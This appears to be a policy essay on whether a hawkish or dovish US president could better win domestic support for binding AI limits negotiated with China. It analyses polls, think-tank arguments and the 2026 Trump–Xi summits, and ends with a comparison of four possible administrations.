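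American companies had conflicting interests in the talks. Nvidia wanted to sell chips to China, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, attended the summits in Beijing and Washington. Some Silicon Valley executives had warned that AI could threaten humanity, and The Business Times describes Trump's and Xi's remarks in September as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed such warnings. Semafor notes that the American developer Anthropic had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model. This refusal is weak evidence of what Anthropic thought of the talks, because a company can favour government talks about AI risks and still refuse to share its models.

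### Whether Trump had an easier time

We don't know whether Trump met less resistance than Biden. Both presidents could make these agreements on their own authority, and the few reactions to Trump's plan were mixed.

The size of the steps probably matters more than which president took them. A dove has less credibility than a hawk when proposing arms cuts, but a dialogue and a hotline involve no cuts. A hawk and a dove should therefore be about equally able to sell these steps, and a calm response to both presidents would not be evidence against a hawk's advantage in selling cuts.

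The two governments may have kept the steps small on purpose. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who thought both sides might prefer to begin with something easy, such as farm trade, because AI and chip controls were so contentious. Chen added that a farm deal could help Trump after the Republicans' losses in that month's midterm elections. Choosing easier issues for these reasons would be another example of the selection effect.

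Biden sought a narrow restriction that China had been reluctant to declare. Trump repeatedly said that he did not want new guardrails, yet came away with a broader principle on military AI. He was reluctant more because he wanted to keep America's lead and avoid regulation than because he feared Xi would cheat. A reputation for toughness on China is a poor guide to whether a president will seek AI limits, because a hawk can want them and a president who is warm towards China can oppose them.

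A binding version of the Shenzhen principle would be a much better test of the hawk's advantage. The United States would have to give up some speed in battle and trust China to do the same. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to verify that a weapon's software will wait for human approval, because its owner could change the software after they left. Senators would have to rely heavily on the president's judgement of China, and a dove who already disliked autonomous weapons would have trouble convincing them that the bargain was safe.

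## Which US administration could sell AI limits with China

A sceptic would support a binding AI limit with China only if they believed that advanced AI is dangerous enough to restrict and that China would keep the agreement. Presidents have a separate reputation on each question. In the nuclear cases the two reputations usually went together, since a president who distrusted Moscow also tended to want more missiles. On AI, a president may be tough on China, opposed to restricting AI, both or neither.

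In Cukierman and Tommasi's theory, a hawk's signature persuades people only if they know the president as someone reluctant to make that particular concession.

By 2026 Trump was better known for opposing limits on AI than for distrusting Xi. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 55 per cent thought he put innovation ahead of safety and 13 per cent thought the opposite. If he signed an agreement with China to limit AI, people could infer that the danger was serious, because he would not otherwise have restrained American companies. They would learn less about whether China would comply, because he has been warm towards Xi. Biden was closer to the reverse, since he restricted chip exports to China and favoured safety rules for AI.

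Unfortunately for Trump, voters need more persuading about China's trustworthiness than about the pace of AI. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a September poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was moving too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. In YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026), 60 per cent called China unfriendly or an enemy, and only 21 per cent called it friendly or an ally.

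Americans who are hawkish on China can still favour a deal with it. American Compass, a conservative think tank, counted people as China hawks if they saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports to China. In its May 2026 survey, 39 per cent of Americans met that definition, and these hawks preferred a deal for closer economic cooperation to a hard line by 55 per cent to 24. The question was about trade, though, and a trade deal requires less trust than an arms limit.

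### The arguments over Trump as negotiator

Mark Beall, once the Pentagon's director of AI strategy, made the case for Trump in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published in Townhall during the Beijing summit. He proposed a "competition floor". The United States would compete as hard as it could above the floor and tighten export controls, but below it the two countries would coordinate on two dangers, AI used as a weapon and AI that escapes human control. He asked only that the summit produce one sentence acknowledging shared risk and that each side name an official to continue the work.

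Beall's argument is about leverage over Beijing and has little to do with winning support at home. He thinks Biden's talks in Geneva failed because the United States had no leverage. But Chinese officials at those talks were already complaining about Biden's chip controls, so lack of leverage can't be the whole explanation.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, claimed that the public was on Trump's side. Salvador (2026) wrote in *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* that 77 per cent of people surveyed supported a deal with China to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but he did not mention that everyone surveyed was Republican. His figures match those in the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), for which Morning Consult questioned 750 Republican voters in May. The poll's sponsor, Americans for Responsible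 Innovation, is an advocacy group that favours safeguards on AI.

The question was also heavily loaded. It included the claims that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence" and that "America, not China" would set the global standard, and it described no restriction on American companies. The answers show that Republicans would like Trump to win a negotiation, but they are poor evidence of how Republicans would react if both sides made concessions.

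An earlier argument for Trump did concern opposition at home. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), Jason Hausenloy proposed that the United States and China ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and keep competing on everything else. He expected hawks to object and thought Trump could dismiss them, as Trump had dismissed those who wanted endless confrontation with Iran. The United States was at war with Iran by the next spring, which weakens the example.

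*Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't* (Wright, 2026) is an Atlantic essay by a former member of Biden's National Security Council. Wright thinks that Trump, like Nixon, is getting away politically with softening American policy towards China, and that Republican hawks would have savaged a Democrat for it. But Wright rejects the rest of the comparison because Nixon gained help against the Soviet Union, whereas Trump relaxed chip controls and cast doubt on American support for Taiwan in return for modest trade deals and a personal bond with Xi.

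Wright says the hawks are silent because they are "cowed by Trump", which is different from trusting his judgement. Senators who keep quiet out of fear don't reassure their colleagues, and they could turn against the agreement once Trump leaves office. Not every conservative was silent, either. Fox News (2026) published a warning that China has traditionally used talks to persuade American presidents to delay action.

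In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the Beijing summit, McGuire doubts that any president could get an effective agreement yet. He led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council and worked on arms control with Russia under Trump. He estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States and thinks it won't accept a limit while it hopes to catch up. He advises holding talks on safety alone and tightening export controls until the lead grows to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it.

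McGuire may be right about Beijing, but his plan would make the agreement harder to sell in Washington, because a country that far ahead of its rival has less reason to restrain itself. When Congress accepted a cap on missiles in 1972, the Soviet Union already had more of them than the United States.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, is more hopeful because Chinese researchers have begun to take extreme risks seriously. He recommends that the two countries compare ways of testing models. China's most persistent request has been for the US to ease chip controls, but Singer and McGuire both reject doing so in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, and Beall wants the controls tightened.

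### What voters would accept

Polls about slowing AI give different results depending on how plainly they are worded about the risk of falling behind. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach over rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals like China. The wording of the careful option left out the risk that the United States might fall behind. In a Politico poll summarised by Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if it meant potentially falling behind. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes a survey by the polling firm Change Research in which a majority chose stricter rules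 even at the risk of losing the lead to China.

Republicans and Democrats differ most on how important it is to lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. A Republican president would therefore have more persuading to do within their own party than a Democratic president would, though Republican voters would also be more willing to listen.

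All these questions were about the United States slowing down or making rules by itself. A limit that also bound China might be more popular than slowing down alone, because it would make falling behind less likely, or less popular, because it would depend on a Chinese promise.

Pew Research Center also found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. If McGuire is right about the eight-month gap, most of the public doesn't know that the United States leads. Kennedy had an easier time in 1963, when senators believed the country could accept some risk. A president could try to correct the public's impression by arguing that an AI limit would preserve the American lead, but that argument might make Beijing less willing to agree.

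Support for domestic safeguards looks sturdier. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), University of Maryland researchers showed people arguments for and against testing AI programs before companies could use them for important decisions, such as on loans or medical coverage. Afterwards, 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats favoured such testing. But respondents had not faced a long campaign against the idea, and support for SALT II fell sharply within months.

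Partisan opposition to an AI limit may be weaker at first than it was to New START. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 22 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans thought Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, would have handled AI regulation about the same as he did, a far higher level of agreement than on other issues. But a president who signs an AI limit may give the other party a reason to oppose it.

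### Companies with money and information

Governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but an AI limit would restrict the most valuable products of private companies, which can lobby, donate and appeal to the public. The companies would also be hard to compensate. Nixon could promise the Joint Chiefs other weapons, but a company may have nothing comparable to sell if the limit applies to its best models.

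But the industry is divided. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require outside tests and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, meaning that the companies were seeking rules that would serve their own interests.

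Sacks's reply weakens an endorsement that could have been powerful. A chief executive who asks for limits that would cost the company money is as persuasive as the defence secretary who advises cancelling a missile, but the advice is much less informative if the limits would protect the leading companies from competitors. An endorsement from a company trying to catch up, or from a chipmaker that would lose sales, would be harder to dismiss.

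The main opposition to AI limits therefore comes from people close to a Republican president. Swartz writes that Trump, Sacks and Senator Ted Cruz have argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead. Republican voters seem less convinced. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked them to choose between Sacks's remark that "we've got to let the private sector cook" and Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe". They preferred Bessent's by 71 per cent to 12. Bessent's statement is easier to agree with, but the gap is large.

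AI developers know a lot about what their models can do, so they could help persuade senators that the danger is real. Singer wants the government to draw on their expertise while remembering that they have interests of their own. But unlike the endorser in Kreps and colleagues' model, developers have no special knowledge of whether China would keep its promise. On that question, senators would still want to hear from intelligence officials and from hawks who had left office, as they did over New START.

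The harder an agreement is to verify, the more people have to trust the president. McGuire thinks nobody could verify an agreement with China at present, while Salvador thinks technical methods would make blind trust unnecessary. Hausenloy suggests tracking large data centres by their power consumption and putting location trackers on AI chips. These methods might reveal a large training run, but they would be less useful for checking how an army uses software it already has. A hawk's reputation should therefore help more in selling limits on military use than limits on training.

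The most obvious concession to hawks would be tighter chip controls. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, likely voters supported a bill to strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports by 66 per cent to 13, with slightly more support among Republicans than Democrats. Moscow apparently tolerated extra military spending as a concession to hawks, but Beijing has complained about chip controls at almost every opportunity. Promising tighter controls to win over American hawks could therefore lose China's support for a deal.

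### How Beijing would read an offer

China's leaders have recently given an unusually conciliatory American president little in return. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, a Brookings Institution study, points out that Beijing publicly rejected Trump's idea of a "G2" in which the two countries would lead the world together, and signalled that it would buy 200 Boeing jets when observers had expected 500.

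Hass thinks Chinese leaders may give more weight to the administration's published strategy than to Trump's praise. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". If Hass is right, Chinese leaders would see an offer of AI limits from Trump as an attempt to lock in an American lead. Mattes and Weeks found similar suspicion of foreign hawks in their experiments.

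Chinese leaders also doubt that Trump's policy will last. They remember that in early 2020 he hailed a trade agreement with China and then blamed the country for COVID-19. They know that most American national security experts want a tougher policy, and that a new president will take office in January 2029. Hass's account suggests that Beijing cares whether a president can win support at home for an agreement, as Goldfien argued, and isn't sure Trump can. A Senate vote for the agreement with support from both parties would probably reassure China more than any president's reputation.

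In Goldfien's theory, the best partner for an elected hawk is a dovish autocrat like Gorbachev, but Xi doesn't fit that description well. In ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap*, the former CIA analyst Jon Czin calls Xi "very unsentimental" about personal relationships and thinks he used the Beijing summit to gain a reprieve from American pressure. Gorbachev promoted officials who favoured cooperation, whereas Xi's long anti-corruption campaign has made officials afraid to show initiative, according to Hass. Xi is also preparing for a fourth term at a party congress in autumn 2027.

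Gorbachev's fate is an obstacle to an agreement with China. When Beall mentioned the superpowers' nuclear agreements to someone in Beijing, the person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists think arms control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders who believe this would be wary of making the kind of concessions that produced the INF Treaty.

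Xi has spoken more warmly about restraining AI than Trump has. Singer adds that Shanghai AI Lab has tested models for extreme risks, and that a co-founder of Anthropic said the results were similar to his company's. Some Chinese concern is probably genuine. But a country that is behind loses little by calling for restraint, since a general slowdown would restrain the leader more. Xi would look more like a dove if he offered to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres.

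### Four possible administrations

The table compares Trump with three kinds of successor. The ratings are judgements based on the historical cases and current polls.

| | Trump, until January 2029 | Republican hostile to China | Democrat tough on China | Democrat known for favouring AI regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to seek a limit | Low but changeable | Low, unless worried about AI | Fairly high | High |
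| Credibility about China | Moderate | High | Moderate | Low |
| Most useful endorsers | China hawks in Congress | AI company leaders | Former Republican officials | Republican China hawks |
| Political cost of tighter chip controls | Some | Very little | Very little | Some |
| Hardest votes to win | Republicans close to the industry | Republicans close to the industry | Republicans | Republicans, by a wider margin |
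| Durability | Poor without a vote in Congress | Good while Republicans govern | Depends on Republican votes | Poor if it passes narrowly |

An AI limit might need fewer votes than a nuclear treaty. A restriction on how companies train models may not count as a limit on armaments, so a president could ask Congress for ordinary legislation. If the Senate keeps its rule that ending debate takes 60 votes, a Democratic president in an evenly divided chamber would need 10 Republicans, compared with 17 for a treaty. A binding limit on military AI would be more likely to need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

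#### Trump

Trump could probably get an AI limit approved. Democrats have nearly always voted for Republican presidents' arms treaties, and 76 per cent of Democrats think AI is moving too fast. Some would still object to China, as Richard Blumenthal did. Many Republicans would also follow Trump, though his authority on AI is weaker than his overall approval suggests. *Trump and AI* found that 77 per cent of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his AI policy. Another 42 per cent were unsure about the policy, and he could still persuade them.

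Trump's willingness to agree to limits is the larger problem. In May he spoke of working with Xi on guardrails. By September he was writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since he changed his position that much in four months, he could change it again, perhaps after a serious accident. A limit that bound China would also address his stated fear of giving it an advantage. But the next president could easily drop anything Trump agreed to on his own authority, as Trump himself dropped the Iran agreement.

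#### A Republican hostile to China

A successor who had attacked Trump for being soft on Beijing would most closely match the theory's hawk. If this president said that China would comply, few Americans could call that judgment naive. The president could also promise tighter chip controls without any political sacrifice at home, having wanted them anyway. But such a president may leave existing agreements and seek few new ones, as George W. Bush did and as Trump did in his first term.

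A Republican president who distrusted both China and the AI companies would have a much better chance of selling limits. Such a candidate is plausible, since 71 per cent of the Republicans surveyed for Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems. That president's signature would add little evidence that AI is dangerous, but most voters already believe it is. It would reassure them about China, which they have more doubts about.

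#### A Democrat tough on China

The nearest precedent is Kennedy, who persuaded most Republican senators to support his test ban. A Democrat who had spent years supporting chip controls and arms for Taiwan could try something similar, and could also offer Republicans tighter controls without losing much political support.

Polarisation makes it harder for a Democratic president to sell an agreement than it was in 1963. Many Republicans would vote against a Democrat's agreement whatever the president's record, and voters tend to assume that Democrats are dovish. The president would probably need former Republican officials to vouch for the agreement, as Obama did. If enough Republican senators then voted for it, a Republican successor would find it somewhat more awkward to leave.

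#### A Democrat known for favouring AI regulation

A president who had long wanted to restrain American AI companies would be the most eager to negotiate, but also the easiest to suspect. Critics could argue that the president was using an unreliable Chinese promise as an excuse to restrain them. The president could not answer that charge by pointing to popular support for regulation, because the charge is about whether China would keep its promise.

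To sell AI limits with China, a president without a hawkish reputation would need strong verification or the endorsement of Republicans known for distrusting Beijing. Those Republicans would probably ask for tighter chip controls and more spending on military AI, which could offset part of the limit. Clinton's nuclear test ban treaty lacked such endorsers, and the Senate rejected it in 1999 even though most of the public supported a ban.

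#### How willing a hawk would have to be

With the invented figures used earlier, a dove produces an approved AI limit 40 per cent of the time. A hawk with a 90 per cent chance of getting a limit approved would have to seek one at least 44 per cent of the time to match that (0.4 ÷ 0.9). This assumes that China is equally willing to deal with either. If China accepted a hawk's offer only three-quarters as often as a dove's, the hawk would have to seek a limit at least 59 per cent of the time.

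Trump's conduct suggests that he is below even the lower threshold. In nearly two years of his second term, he has not proposed a limit on building advanced AI and has repeatedly spoken against guardrails. A Republican hostile to China would probably be below it too, unless also worried about AI. A tough Democrat could do better than either, even if only moderately likely to seek a limit and to get it approved. With a 70 per cent chance of the first and a 65 per cent chance of the second, such a president would produce a limit about 46 per cent of the time.

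An AI limit under any of these successors would be years away. Obama entered office in January 2009 wanting an arms treaty with Russia, and the Senate approved New START in December 2010. A president who took office in January 2029 and moved just as quickly would win approval for an AI limit in December 2030, four years from now. Supporters of AI limits therefore have good reason to press Trump for one now, even if he is unlikely to agree.
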